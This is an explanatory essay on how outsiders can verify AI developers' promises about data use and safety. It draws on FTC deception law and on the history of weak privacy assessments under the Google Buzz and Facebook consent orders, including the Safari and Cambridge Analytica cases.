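# Making AI developers' data-use and safety commitments externally verifiable

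## What outsiders need in order to check a developer's promise

AI developers publish commitments about how they will handle data and safety. A company might say whether it will use customers' documents to train its models, which learn patterns from large collections of text, images and other material. It might also say which dangerous abilities it will test for before it releases a model. Developers make most of these promises voluntarily, choose the wording themselves and report on their own compliance. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, runs a website called the Transparency Hub that describes how it is meeting its voluntary commitments. To check such an account, an outsider needs evidence the company did not select and a promise precise enough for that evidence to count against it.

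### Promises about data and promises about safety

The simplest data promise is not to train on what customers type in. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, which cover business customers, state that "Anthropic may not train models on Customer Content from Services." Customer Content means everything a customer or its users submit and everything the model returns. Under Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, a business can waive this protection by switching on a setting called Development Partner Mode, which lets Anthropic train on its data.

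Anthropic may train on consumers' material unless they opt out in their account settings, according to a copy of the Claude.ai terms posted by ConductAtlas, a site that monitors such documents. Even if they opt out, Anthropic will still use material they have sent feedback on and material flagged for safety review. Anthropic also promises businesses that it will promptly delete their content on request, except for copies it is legally required to keep and copies in automated backups. Other promises concern where training data comes from. OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* lists publicly available knowledge on the internet and data from partnerships among the company's sources.

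To prove a breach, an outsider who found a customer's text in a training set would also have to show that the customer had not opted in and that the same text was not on the public web.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a plan that links dangerous capabilities to safeguards, is a convenient source of safety promises. Anthropic was the first company to publish a policy of this kind, in September 2023, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). The company has rewritten the policy several times since, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July.

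Some safety promises commit a developer to examine its models before release or at set intervals. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised a written report on the risk of sabotage by each future frontier model clearly more capable than that one, and in February 2026 it published one for Claude Opus 4.6. Other promises require stronger safeguards once a model's dangerous capabilities reach a threshold. The 2024 version of Anthropic's policy required stricter security and stricter controls on use at certain capability levels, and in May 2026 the company redrew its threshold for help with novel chemical and biological weapons. Developers also promise resources. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals that accompanies the policy, included launching "moonshot" research projects, and in April 2026 the company announced that it had done so. An outsider can confirm that a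 project exists far more easily than they can find out how many people or how much computing power it has.

Observers disagree about how binding any of this is. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) objected that the 2026 policy contains no hard commitments, and that the company promises to make a good argument about risk and then decides for itself what counts as one. GovAI's researchers were more favourable. They valued the added transparency, though they noted that it still rests largely on self-reporting, and they preferred honesty about constraints to promises the company would not keep in practice.

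Data-use and safety promises require different evidence. Most data promises are promises not to do something. To confirm that a developer never trained on a given file, a checker needs some view of everything the developer did train on. A promise to run a test is easier to check in one respect, because a single dated record can show that the test took place. But judging whether the test was any good takes expert judgement, which checking a data promise rarely requires.

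### Why some promises cannot be checked

OpenAI's page for business customers says that by default the company does not train on data from ChatGPT Enterprise, its API and several other named products. That promise is checkable, unlike the page's declaration that trust, security and privacy are "at the core of our mission".

The second statement names an act (training) and a dataset (the inputs and outputs of listed products), and it implies a period (as long as the default applies to the customer). Anthropic's terms define the period more precisely. They bind from the day a customer accepts them or first uses the service, and the company can change them on 30 days' notice but not retroactively. One customer's prompt in a training file from the covered period, with no opt-in on record, would therefore be strong evidence of a breach. No file could be similar evidence against "we take privacy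 seriously", because a company could have a data leak every month and still maintain, perhaps sincerely, that it took privacy seriously.

Deadlines are useful for the same reason. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its scaling policy and reported that it had finished its latest round of tests three days after a three-month deadline. The delay was trivial, and Anthropic judged that it posed minimal risk. But the company could identify the delay, and outsiders could hold it to the deadline, only because the policy set a specific time limit.

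A precisely worded promise may still be unchecked. On its enterprise privacy page, updated in January 2026, OpenAI promises not to train on business data by default and reports a completed SOC 2 audit, a standard examination of a service company's internal safeguards. OpenAI says the audit confirmed that its safeguards meet industry standards for security and confidentiality. A company could meet those standards and keep intruders out of a customer's files, but still train its own models on them.

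### How US law reaches a voluntary promise

The main legal route in the United States is through the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection and competition agency. Section 5 of the FTC Act outlaws "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce", as summarised in the FTC's overview of its powers, revised in July 2025. A company may be free to promise nothing about training, but breaking a promise it has made can be deception.

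The FTC's test for deception dates from a policy statement it sent to Congress (FTC, 1983). A statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning likely to affect what the consumer buys or does. The FTC does not have to show that anyone was actually deceived, and it presumes that express claims are material.

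A flat promise not to train on customer data fits this test well, but vague assurances do not, because the FTC generally does not pursue "puffing", the obvious exaggeration that ordinary consumers do not take seriously. The distinction is not always clear. The agency once refused to excuse the words "electronic miracle" in a television antenna advertisement because the surrounding claims made them more believable.

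FTC staff applied the law to AI developers in a January 2024 post. They wrote that a company may be liable if it promises not to use customer data to train its models and then does so "directly or through workarounds". This includes promises made in its terms of service, in promotional material or on an online marketplace, and promises to businesses as well as individual consumers. Staff also warned companies against quietly rewriting their terms to permit data uses they had previously ruled out.

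The rule less clearly covers safety promises. In the 1983 statement, the FTC also presumes that health and safety claims are material, which would help it enforce a promise to test a product before release. A pledge to spend a certain share of a budget on research is harder to bring under the rule, because few customers choose a chatbot based on research spending.

If the FTC has reason to believe that a company has broken the law, it can issue a complaint. The company can settle without admitting liability by accepting a consent order, which binds it to stated duties, often for 20 years. The agency takes public comments for 30 days before deciding whether to make the order final. The FTC cannot seek civil penalties, which are fines payable to the government, for a first violation of Section 5. Bloomberg Law's *FTC Leverages Its Limited Clout in Facebook Settlement* quotes Joe Simons, then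 the FTC's chairman, telling reporters that "if you're not under order, we can't get civil penalties."

If a company breaks a final order, however, a federal court can impose a civil penalty of up to $53,088 per violation, and each day of a continuing violation counts as a separate violation. That maximum is listed in *Adjustment of civil monetary penalty amounts* in the eCFR, the online code of federal regulations, as of July 2026. Megan Gray, a lawyer who was then a fellow at Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society, argued in *Understanding and Improving Privacy "Audits" under FTC Orders* (2018) that people often overrate the threat, because the statute and the case law limit how far the violations can multiply.

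A first offence can still be expensive. Some other statutes, including the one on children's online privacy, allow civil penalties for a first violation. Settlements can also require payment. In August 2026 the FTC (2026) finalised orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay a total of $930,000 over allegedly false claims about an AI-powered marketing service. For an AI developer, the most expensive remedy may be deletion, since the FTC has made businesses delete models and algorithms built with unlawfully obtained data.

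Few companies reach the second stage. According to GAO's *Internet Privacy*, a 2019 report by Congress's auditors, the FTC brought 101 internet privacy actions in the ten years to June 2018. Nearly all ended in settlements, and two led to penalties for breaking an earlier settlement. In 14 of the 101, the FTC required outside checks on compliance, lasting 17.5 years on average. The order proposed for the dating service OkCupid in March 2026 required neither outside checks nor a privacy programme, according to the law firm Venable's *FTC OkCupid Settlement*.

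A 2018 opinion article for the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) described the result as one free "bite at the apple", and perhaps more than one, because a second violation often falls outside the wording of the first order. The FTC also needs grounds to suspect a violation before it can act, so the quality of outside checks is important.

### What the checkers' terms mean

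Many FTC orders require an *assessment*, a periodic report by an outside professional, the *assessor*. A report can be called an assessment regardless of how much the assessor tests. Officials and journalists often call these reports audits, as the GAO did in its count, but much of the criticism of them concerns the difference between an assessment and an audit.

Gray borrows an example about passwords from a security expert, and it can be extended to illustrate the other terms. Suppose a company states in writing that strong passwords protect its staff accounts. That statement is a *management assertion*. The company's rule that passwords must have at least twelve characters and the software that is supposed to reject shorter ones are *controls*, which are procedures meant to reduce a stated risk. The *criteria* are the benchmarks for judging whether the controls work, for example that no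 company account can have a password below a certain strength.

In an *attestation engagement*, an accountant gives an opinion on whether the management assertion holds under stated criteria. The accountant might read the password policy, ask the head of IT whether staff follow it, and conclude that they do. An *audit*, in the sense that matters for checking promises, tests what happens in practice against criteria the company did not choose alone. For example, the auditor might try to set the password "1234" to see whether the system rejects it.

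Accountants use the words more loosely and count an attestation as one type of audit. Gray objects that an attestation lets management select the criteria, and that "testing" a control can consist of asking employees questions that repeat the company's assertion. The process can then become circular, with the assessor certifying that a privacy programme is reasonable because the company asserted that it was. Gray quotes another expert who compared attestation to an athlete designing the high-jump bar, deciding how high to set it, and receiving a certificate for clearing it. Google chose attestation for the assessments under its 2011 order.

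Gray thinks attestations can still be useful. She writes that one with detailed enough criteria would look very much like an audit, and that the profession's standards forbid leaving out factors that would change the conclusion.

The same distinction applies to a promise not to train on customer data. In a weak check, outsiders would confirm that the developer has a policy and that its engineers know about it. In a strong one, they would trace where customer files go, or plant a distinctive text in a customer account and search the training data for it.

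### Five questions for any outside check

Whatever the promise, five questions bring out how much a check is worth.

1. Who writes the criteria? A company that sets its own can pass while doing what its customers thought it had promised not to do.

2. Who chooses and pays the checker? Under the FTC's privacy orders the company normally hires its assessor, and Gray found that the contracts between them were not public. Anthropic has moved part of this choice away from its management for reviews of its risk reports. Since April 2026 its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a governance body whose trustees are meant to be independent of the company's finances, can request an outside review and has the power to approve the reviewers.

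3. What evidence does the checker test? The range runs from policy documents and interviews to system records and live experiments. Gray cites a review of Uber's data security in which the reviewers read policies, talked to employees and found the programme reasonably designed, while stating that a technical audit was outside their scope.

4. Who sees the result? Researchers and advocacy groups had to file freedom-of-information requests for FTC assessments, according to the IAPP article, and received heavily redacted copies. Under some orders the later assessments might not even go to the FTC. Companies do have trade secrets and security details to protect, so the practical issue is often whether someone independent sees the full version.

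5. What follows a failure? It may be a court penalty, a contract claim, bad publicity or nothing. A business customer that caught Anthropic training on its data could go to arbitration, but the commercial terms generally cap damages at the fees it paid over the previous 12 months. Where a promise is purely voluntary, the company can also change it. After the late tests of 2024, Anthropic extended the interval between tests from three months to six, explaining that it wanted to avoid rushed, lower-quality work.

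## Google's 2011 order: assessments against the company's own criteria

On February 9, 2010, Google launched a social network called Buzz inside Gmail. It built users' initial lists of connections from the names and email contacts they had supplied for Gmail. Gmail users could click "Sweet! Check out Buzz" or "Nah, go to my inbox". The FTC later alleged that Google enrolled some of the people who clicked "Nah" in parts of Buzz anyway. It also alleged that Google had not properly told those who clicked "Sweet!" that the identities of the people they emailed most would become public by default. Thousands of users complained, worried about contacts who included ex-spouses, patients and business competitors.

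Google's privacy policy had promised that before using people's registration details for a new purpose, "we will ask for your consent". The promise was specific, and anyone with a Gmail account could see Google breaking it. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, filed a complaint with the FTC a week after Google Buzz launched, as it recounts in *In re Google Buzz*. Google settled in March 2011 without admitting a violation.

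### What the order required

The FTC's *Google, Inc.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2011) describes the settlement's terms. The settlement barred Google from misrepresenting how it protected people's information, and required it to get users' express consent before sharing their information with third parties in ways that contradicted its earlier statements. Google also had to run a "comprehensive privacy program", which no FTC settlement had required before. It had to put named employees in charge, identify foreseeable privacy risks, design and test controls for them, choose suitable service providers, and adjust the programme as its business changed.

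An outside professional had to assess the programme within 180 days and then every two years for 20 years. Privacy International's *FTC consent decree and Google's Buzz social media integration* gives the end date as 2031. The assessor had to certify that the programme met the order's requirements and that the controls worked well enough to give "reasonable assurance" of privacy. Google had to keep the materials used for each assessment for three years, and any documents that cast doubt on its compliance for five years.

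One commissioner, J. Thomas Rosch, had substantial reservations about the consent clause, but not about the assessments. He pointed out that Google had never promised to make people opt in, and he worried that the FTC would use the clause as leverage against Google's competitors.

Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, a consumer group, asked for stricter requirements for the privacy programme. The FTC (2011) replied that it had left Google "some flexibility" to encourage new privacy technology and keep pace with a changing market. The agency finalised the order unchanged in October 2011. EPIC's *FTC Finalizes Google Buzz Settlement but Fails to Adopt Any Recommended Safeguards* (2011) criticised the agency for adopting none of the public's recommendations.

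FTC officials expected a lot from the outside checks, which the agency's press release called "audits". Gray quotes David Vladeck, then head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, who said auditors would make sure that Google and Facebook were "actually meeting the commitments laid out in their privacy policy". His colleague Jim Kohm thought an audit might take six months and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. But the order required the assessor to certify a programme, not to test each promise in Google's privacy policy.

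### How the first assessment worked

Google hired the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC), whose report is dated June 22, 2012. EPIC obtained a redacted copy that September through a freedom-of-information request. The public version is 22 pages long according to Gray, while the report is 30 pages long according to the Daily Herald's *Facebook's handpicked watchdogs gave it high marks for privacy*.

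Because Google had chosen an attestation, its managers first asserted in writing that the company had the privacy programme the order required. They selected the criteria for judging that assertion and listed the controls meant to satisfy each criterion. PwC then tested the controls and gave its opinion that they were effective, "based upon the Google Privacy Program" as management had set it out.

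Gray reduces the criteria to seven points:

1. Google has a comprehensive privacy programme in writing.
2. Particular employees work on it.
3. Google has a process for assessing privacy risks and tries to reduce them.
4. It has procedures for dealing with the risks it identifies.
5. It monitors how well the programme works.
6. It has contracts with outside firms that are capable of protecting privacy.
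7. It adjusts the programme when its business changes.

Gray calls these points "so vague or duplicative as to be meaningless". Some of the vagueness came from the order itself, because most of the points closely follow the FTC's list of what the programme had to contain.

PwC looked for evidence that Google had put each point into practice. According to Gray, PwC found a public privacy policy, staff who focused on privacy risks, training for some employees, privacy settings for users, a form for managers to complete when a privacy issue arose, and privacy clauses in contracts. A company could have all of these and still use its customers' email contacts for a purpose the customers had never agreed to.

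PwC also reported that Google had 30,000 employees and 70 offices in 40 countries, and sorted all of the company's user data into three categories. Two were log data and account data. The third is redacted, so the public cannot tell all the kinds of information the programme was meant to protect.

For the period from April 2016 to April 2018, Google had replaced PwC with Ernst & Young (EY). EY's *Independent Assessor's Transmittal Letter on Google LLC's Privacy Program*, dated June 2018, describes the method more fully. The assessment is again based on seven "Google-specific statements" with a list of controls. Some controls are substantial, such as requiring a privacy review before a product launch and having privacy engineers audit code. Others are closer to office administration, such as keeping an online chart of who works on privacy. Three controls appear twice, under different criteria.

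EY interviewed employees, watched controls in operation, inspected documents and, where appropriate, tested samples. It wrote that it never relied on interviews alone. This approach is considerably better than the weakest attestation Gray describes.

However, the assessment still had the circularity that Gray worries about. EY checked whether Google's criteria were relevant, objective, measurable and complete, as the accounting profession's standards require. But it judged completeness against "the risks identified by Google's privacy risk assessment". If Google overlooked a risk, its criteria could omit that risk and still count as complete. This is a serious weakness because, as Gray notes, the FTC's privacy cases usually come from problems that a company overlooked or disclosed badly rather than from deliberate wrongdoing.

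Google could satisfy one of the controls just by having privacy settings. The control was that Google "facilitates transparency and choice by providing end-user privacy settings", and EY noted that these settings let people manage location data. In August 2018, two months after EY signed its report, EPIC wrote to the FTC about a report that Google tracked the location of users who had opted out. The FTC confirmed that it was reviewing Google's compliance with the order. The allegation does not establish that EY did its work badly, but it concerned whether a setting did what users expected, which Google had not worded the control to cover.

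The assessment of staff training has the same problem. EY reported that Google required new employees to complete privacy training within 90 days and that managers followed up on completion. A congressional staffer quoted in MLex's *FTC-mandated privacy assessments fall short of expectations* (2019) complained that assessments measure whether people sit through the training, but not whether they follow the rules afterward.

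### What Gray and Hoofnagle found missing

Chris Hoofnagle, a law professor at Berkeley, examined Google's first report in a 2016 article. In the abstract, reproduced in Public Citizen's *Hoofnagle on the FTC's Privacy Assessments*, he argues that confusion between assessments and formal audits lets the FTC and the companies oversell the reports. Gray's 2018 paper discusses in more detail what an assessor should have examined.

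The biggest omission Gray identifies is a map of data flows, which traces each type of personal information from collection, through every system and person with access to it, to any outside firm that receives it. She says that these maps are usually the key part of a privacy audit, and that without one it is practically impossible to evaluate compliance with any standard. Her sources include a privacy audit checklist by Keith Enright, who later became Google's director of privacy legal. EY addressed its 2018 report to him.

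Gray found no sign of such maps in the redacted reports and inferred that the companies did not make them. EY's account makes that inference less certain. Before launching anything the company classed as affecting privacy, Google's product teams had to write a privacy design document recording what data the product would collect, how Google would use it and who would receive it. A full set of these documents would partly serve as a map. But they describe plans, so an auditor would still need to compare them with what the products did after launch. An auditor would likewise need to compare an AI developer's promise not to train on customer files with what the developer did.

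Gray also objects that PwC assessed the whole company at once. Search, email, YouTube and self-driving cars handle very different information, and she reads the profession's guidance as requiring separate assessments of a large company's product lines. Hoofnagle asked how such a short document could cover them all. The public versions also don't explain how the many companies Google bought became part of the privacy programme. One assessment mentioned Google's purchase of Motorola but excluded Motorola's compliance for more than a year afterwards.

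The assessments do not seem to have covered whether users understood and agreed to what Google did with their data. This is surprising, because the order resulted from a launch in which Google signed up people who had clicked "Nah".

Finally, Gray found no inventory of Google's privacy promises. Google made them in many places, including a YouTube channel about privacy, but the assessments appear to consider only its official privacy policy. Within months of the order, Google had broken a promise it made outside that policy.

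### The Safari case

In February 2012, the Wall Street Journal reported that Google and other advertising companies had used special code to bypass the privacy settings of Apple's Safari browser. Public scrutiny of the practice began with that article, according to Inside Privacy, a legal blog. Google had told Safari users that it would not show them targeted advertisements or place tracking cookies, which are small files that can be used to follow people's browsing. According to Bloomberg Law's *The FTC v. Google Saga*, Google had also told them they did not need to do anything to opt out.

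The FTC charged Google with misrepresentation in violation of the Buzz order. In August 2012, Google agreed to pay $22.5 million, then the largest penalty the agency had obtained for violating one of its orders. Google also had to disable the cookies.

Gray points out that PwC's first assessment covered the period the FTC examined in the Safari case. PwC signed its report four months after the Journal's article and less than two months before the settlement. According to MLex, PwC concluded that Google "has implemented and maintains a comprehensive Privacy Program", and the public version of the report does not mention Safari. The Daily Herald notes that Hoofnagle found "not a whiff of noncompliance" in the report, although Google was also accused in the same period of snooping on internet traffic and scanning users' emails.

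PwC's conclusion and the FTC's charge could both be correct. A company can have a privacy programme with staff, training and risk assessments and still tell Safari users something untrue. The FTC obtained its penalty under the order's ban on misrepresentation, and the evidence that prompted it came from journalists. An outsider could test the promise about cookies by visiting websites in Safari and seeing which cookies appeared. Testing whether a programme is "reasonably designed" to "address" privacy risks is far harder, and Gray notes that the FTC would have to prove its case with no agreed standard of what is reasonable. Hoofnagle made a similar point in his 2016 book on the FTC, warning that Google could comply "substantially" with the order and "still be inadequate to protect privacy in a meaningful way" (quoted in Tushnet, 2016, *Chris Jay Hoofnagle, Federal Trade Commission Privacy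 Law and Policy*).

### The case for the assessors

PwC and EY can reasonably argue that they did what the order required. The FTC never defined "assessment". It required a qualified, independent professional who used "procedures and standards generally accepted in the profession", and attestation engagements meet that description. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) publishes detailed privacy principles that would have been a more demanding test, but Gray acknowledges that the AICPA only recommends them. If the FTC had argued in court that an attestation was not an assessment, it would have risked losing, because judges often interpret an ambiguous term against whoever drafted it. Gray suggests a court might instead apply the word's ordinary dictionary meaning.

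The redactions also make it hard to judge the assessors fairly. According to EPIC's notice *EPIC FOIA Uncovers Google's Privacy Assessment for Consent Order Compliance* (2012), the FTC withheld information about the audit process, the procedures for assessing controls and the techniques for identifying risks. NFOIC's *Google privacy audit leaves lingering questions* reports that some of PwC's findings on how well the controls worked are also missing. PwC may have discussed Safari in a passage the public cannot read, and it may have tested more than its critics could see. Gray is careful to write that the redacted assessments "do not appear" to cover a subject.

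This uncertainty weakens the criticism of PwC's testing more than the criticism of the criteria. The seven points are public, and none of them concerns whether Google kept a particular promise, so even a very thorough test of them could have missed the Safari problem.

The FTC defended the system for years, and a spokesman said the commission believed the audits worked. Vladeck, who had promoted them in 2012, was less sure by 2019. "Now that we know what we know, we probably would write them differently," he told MLex.

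### Upromise and LifeLock

The FTC has penalised a company over poor assessments. Upromise, a membership reward service for people saving for college, came under an FTC order in 2012 after a dispute over its data collection. The order required outside assessments of any service that offered consumers downloadable browser toolbars. Upromise then encouraged customers to download a toolbar called RewardU, but the assessments it submitted did not evaluate it. In its complaint, the FTC (2017) called the assessments "impermissibly narrow in scope".

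Upromise agreed to pay a $500,000 civil penalty. It is unclear what the penalty for the faulty assessments alone would have been, because the sum also settled charges that Upromise had failed to explain the toolbar's data collection clearly between March 2013 and January 2016 (dates from JD Supra). The violation was unusually easy to prove because the order specified toolbars and the assessor had not looked at the toolbar. A similar gap would be much harder to prove under Google's order, which covered all its products without telling the assessor to examine any particular one.

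The FTC also tightened the checks on Upromise. Gray reports that under the new order, the agency had to approve the assessor and the assessment's scope and design in advance. A separate specialist in website design and user experience had to certify that the company's disclosures were clear and that it obtained proper consent.

The LifeLock case raised the separate question of whether a favourable assessment should protect a company. LifeLock sold protection against identity theft, and an outside assessor had approved its data security. In 2015 the FTC pursued the company anyway, for contempt of an earlier court order. According to Gray, contempt requires "clear and convincing" evidence, a higher standard than the FTC would face under an administrative order like Google's. Commissioner Maureen Ohlhausen dissented. In Gray's summary, she thought the FTC should not fault a company's data security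 if a third-party assessor had approved it.

Ohlhausen's position has some appeal, because a company that pays for a professional check the government requires will want to rely on the result. But if approval were a complete defence, a company that selected its own criteria could largely decide what the FTC could punish. A middle course would be to reduce the penalty for a company that had relied on an assessment in good faith. Gray cites a 1987 case in which a court treated a company's notice to the FTC as a mitigating factor but not as an excuse.

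### Gray's proposed repairs

Gray thought the FTC could improve assessments considerably without abandoning attestation. It could tell an assessor in advance what the next report should cover, or insist on a revised report when one was too general. It could also hire a consulting firm to write a common audit protocol, as the Department of Health and Human Services did with KPMG in 2011 to check compliance with health privacy law, though she thought the FTC would need extra money from Congress to hire one.

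Gray's most ambitious proposal was for the FTC to hire and direct the assessors while the companies paid. She argues that a law restricting agencies from receiving money outside their budgets does not prevent this, because an FTC order can require a company to spend money on preventing future violations. The FTC's 2016 order against Herbalife, a multi-level marketing company, was a partial precedent. Under that order, an independent auditor needed the agency's approval for its work plan and budget, and the agency could dismiss the auditor.

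Gray also wanted the FTC to publish assessments with fewer redactions, since accounting firms might rely less on management's word if outsiders could read the results. She suggested requiring assessors to consider credible complaints from consumer groups, reducing penalties for companies that report their own violations, and having boards take responsibility for compliance. She also wanted the FTC to state plainly that passing an assessment did not protect a company from enforcement.

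Not all of these changes would have helped with Safari. An assessor hired by the FTC but given the same seven criteria could have reached the same conclusion as PwC. An assessor who had a list of everything Google had promised, and who tested what its cookies did in each browser, would have been much more likely to find the problem.

FTC chairman Joe Simons told MLex in March 2019 that the agency was reviewing the language it used for assessments. The redesigned Facebook order of 2020 adopted several ideas Gray had proposed, including FTC approval of the assessor, limits on relying on management's assertions, and a larger role for the board. However, Facebook, rather than the FTC, continued to hire the assessor.

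## Facebook's orders: clean reports during Cambridge Analytica, then a stricter design

The FTC finalised its first order against Facebook in July 2012, nine months after its order against Google. It required much the same privacy programme and outside assessments. Facebook hired PwC to do the assessments, and PwC had also carried out Google's first one.

The case began with complaints from EPIC and other consumer groups. Much of it concerned outside apps, such as games and quizzes, that people connect to their Facebook accounts. Facebook let users limit their information to an audience such as "Friends Only", but the FTC alleged that it still shared the information with apps those friends used. The FTC also alleged that Facebook claimed to certify the security of "Verified Apps" but did not, according to Cotchett, Pitre & McCarthy's *Consolidated Shareholder Derivative Complaint* (2018).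 Facebook denied wrongdoing, according to the FTC's *Commission Decision Regarding Section 5(b) Modification Authority* (2025), but accepted an order that barred it from misrepresenting what it shared with outside companies or how it verified those companies' privacy protections.

### The assessments and Cambridge Analytica

Aleksandr Kogan, a researcher at Cambridge University, built a quiz app used by about 270,000 people, who were told their data was for academic purposes. At the time, Facebook also let apps collect information about users' friends, so Kogan's app gathered data on as many as 87 million people. Kogan sold the data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm that worked for Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign. EPIC dates the improper collection from 2014 to 2016, while Engadget's *FTC-mandated audit cleared Facebook's privacy policies in 2017* (2018) puts the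 app's collection in 2014. Facebook learned of the sale in late 2015, and the scandal became public in March 2018.

| Period PwC assessed | PwC's view of the privacy controls | Events |
|---|---|---|
| August 2012 to February 2013 | Effective | The FTC had finalised its order in July 2012 |
| February 2013 to February 2015 | Effective | Kogan's app collected the data |
| February 2015 to February 2017 | Effective | Facebook learned that Kogan had sold the data |
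| February 2017 to February 2019 | Not effective, though PwC did not complete its work | The scandal became public and the FTC started investigating |

PwC wrote in its report on the third period that Facebook's controls were "operating with sufficient effectiveness to provide reasonable assurance" of privacy, the Jersey Evening Post reported. Facebook had known about the sale for more than half of that period.

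### Why the control over outside apps passed

The reports on the second and third periods describe Facebook's controls over outside apps in the same words, and EPIC quotes them. Facebook had "implemented mechanisms" to obtain users' consent before giving developers nonpublic information. It also "requires developers who access non-public APIs to agree" to its policies (an API is the channel through which an app requests data). PwC could confirm the second control by checking that developers had to accept the policies. Kogan broke Facebook's terms by selling the data, but the control as worded did not require Facebook to check whether developers followed the policies they had accepted.

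Facebook had few ways of finding out. Sandy Parakilas, a former employee, told the British Parliament in March 2018 that the company lost sight of data once it left Facebook's servers. If someone reported abuse, Facebook could question the developer, demand an audit of the developer's data storage, ban the app or sue. PwC could have asked how often Facebook demanded those audits, or asked for a list of developers known to have misused data. After late 2015, an accurate list would have included Kogan. The public version of the 2017 report does not make clear whether Facebook told PwC about him.

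The consent control was also weak, because the setting that let people stop their friends' apps from taking their data was hard to find. Senator Catherine Cortez Masto argued in 2018 that Facebook had not met the order's requirements because it buried consent in privacy settings. PwC's favourable opinion suggests the firm accepted these settings as sufficient, even though most of the people whose data Kogan collected had never seen his app.

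The shareholders' complaint goes further and alleges that PwC accepted management's assertions without verifying them. This probably overstates the problem. PwC's reports included a section on the tests it performed and their results, and EPIC describes PwC interviewing employees and observing the controls. As with Google, the assessor seems to have tested what the company wrote down, which was too little.

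EPIC also found that the 2017 report did not mention a major change to the system under assessment, Facebook's 2015 restriction of the API that had given apps access to friends' data. According to EPIC, the reports also did not discuss the special access to user data that Facebook gave at least 60 device makers. MLex points out that PwC's first report, in 2013, did contain a caveat about device makers, but PwC still gave a favourable opinion.

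The FTC read these reports and asked about them, but didn't ask the questions that would have exposed Cambridge Analytica. In June 2015 it asked why PwC had excluded Facebook's "independently operated affiliates" and whether PwC had examined how acquisitions affected the privacy programme. Facebook (2015) replied that the programme consisted of nine assertions supported by 61 controls, and described how the controls applied to companies it bought. PwC added a letter, addressed to Facebook, in which it called Facebook's answer "consistent with our understanding" and confirmed that the independent affiliates were outside the assessment, except where they used Facebook's controls.

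The FTC asked about acquisitions again in June 2017, about a year and a half after Facebook learned of Kogan's sale. Facebook wrote another long reply, and PwC endorsed it in one paragraph. EPIC says the FTC accepted both sets of answers without further inquiry.

Some of the FTC's other questions were closer to the violations it later alleged. In April 2016, it warned Facebook that links to long terms and policies would not adequately disclose that a new product used people's login details for advertising. Three years later, it charged Facebook with failing to disclose that it used phone numbers for advertising after collecting them for a security feature. EPIC found no letter from these years in which the FTC told Facebook outright that it had violated the order.

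### PwC's different verdict in 2019

PwC delivered its fourth report to Facebook on June 6, 2019. According to The Hill's *Latest audit faulted Facebook for failing to protect user privacy*, PwC said it could not complete the assessment, but would have concluded that the controls were not effective enough if it had. PwC found that Facebook had not properly authorised developers, vetted new products or managed its privacy training, and that its control for handling privacy incidents, including misuse of data by outside companies, was "not appropriately designed and implemented".

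The assessor and the order were the same as in 2017, but greater scrutiny would have made a fourth favourable opinion very hard to defend. The FTC had been investigating for more than a year, Congress had questioned Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and shareholders had accused PwC of wrongly certifying the programme.

PwC may also have tested differently. Checking whether a company has a suitable process for detecting misuse is more demanding than checking whether developers have agreed to its terms, but the 2012 order allowed PwC to make the more demanding check from the start. Facebook's programme may have become worse, though this seems less likely because the company had tightened apps' access to data in 2015 and announced further restrictions in 2018. The most plausible explanation is that scrutiny led PwC to test more rigorously or to interpret the results less generously,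 though the public record does not show which.

Seven weeks later, the FTC announced charges that Facebook had misled users about their control over their data and about what outside developers could obtain, and had failed to maintain a reasonable privacy programme. PwC had assessed that programme favourably three times. The FTC also alleged that Facebook punished developers less severely for breaking its rules if they brought in a lot of revenue. An assessor could have looked for this by comparing the penalties Facebook imposed with the revenue from each developer.

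### LabMD and the terms of the 2020 order

In June 2018, while the FTC was investigating Facebook, a federal appeals court struck down the agency's data security order against LabMD, a medical laboratory, because the order was too vague to enforce. The ruling suggested that the duty to run a "reasonably designed" privacy programme in Google's and Facebook's existing orders might have the same defect. According to PubKGroup's *FTC Points to Three Key Changes*, the FTC held a hearing on how to improve its data security orders, then made companies' duties more specific, held assessors more accountable, and gave duties to senior executives and boards. Facebook's new order has all three features.

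In July 2019, Facebook agreed to the order and a $5 billion civil penalty. The penalty equaled roughly 27 days of its revenue, based on the $16.9 billion it reported for the second quarter. Two FTC commissioners dissented because they thought the settlement was too weak. A federal judge approved it on April 23, 2020, and the FTC issued the revised order four days later. The revised order changed the answers to all five questions about outside checks, some much more than others.

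The order sets detailed minimum requirements for the privacy programme, and the FTC's *Preliminary Finding of Facts in Support of the Order to Show Cause* lists those for outside apps. Every year, each developer must certify that it complies with Facebook's terms and state why it needs each type of data, and Facebook must cut off developers that don't. Facebook must also monitor developers through "ongoing manual reviews and automated scans", and test their compliance at least once every 12 months. When it finds a violation, it must base the punishment on the harm, any malice or previous violations, and the law, so it can't go easier on a developer because of the revenue that developer brings in.

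Under these terms, an assessor could not pass Facebook just because developers had clicked "agree". Facebook must also review the privacy risks of every new or modified product before launch. It still writes the individual safeguards, so it keeps some control over what the assessor tests.

**The choice of assessor** changed least. As under the 2012 order, Facebook selects its assessor, subject to the FTC's approval. It chose Protiviti, a consulting firm, and sought approval from the FTC, the Department of Justice and the new independent privacy committee of its board.

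The later order limits how far the assessor can rely on management's assertions. It calls for "an independent review" of the programme and requires the report to identify gaps and weaknesses. PwC's earlier reports gave a single overall opinion, which could hide such weaknesses.

The FTC, the Department of Justice and the board committee receive the assessment, but the public still sees only a redacted version. Between assessments, Facebook must also tell the FTC about any incident that compromises the data of 500 or more users. If this duty had existed in 2015, Facebook would probably have had to tell the FTC about Kogan more than two years before the public found out.

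**Consequences.** Zuckerberg must certify every quarter that the company is complying, so he cannot easily leave this to his privacy staff. He and the assessor also receive quarterly summaries of the risks found in product reviews. As before, Facebook can face further civil penalties if it breaks the order.

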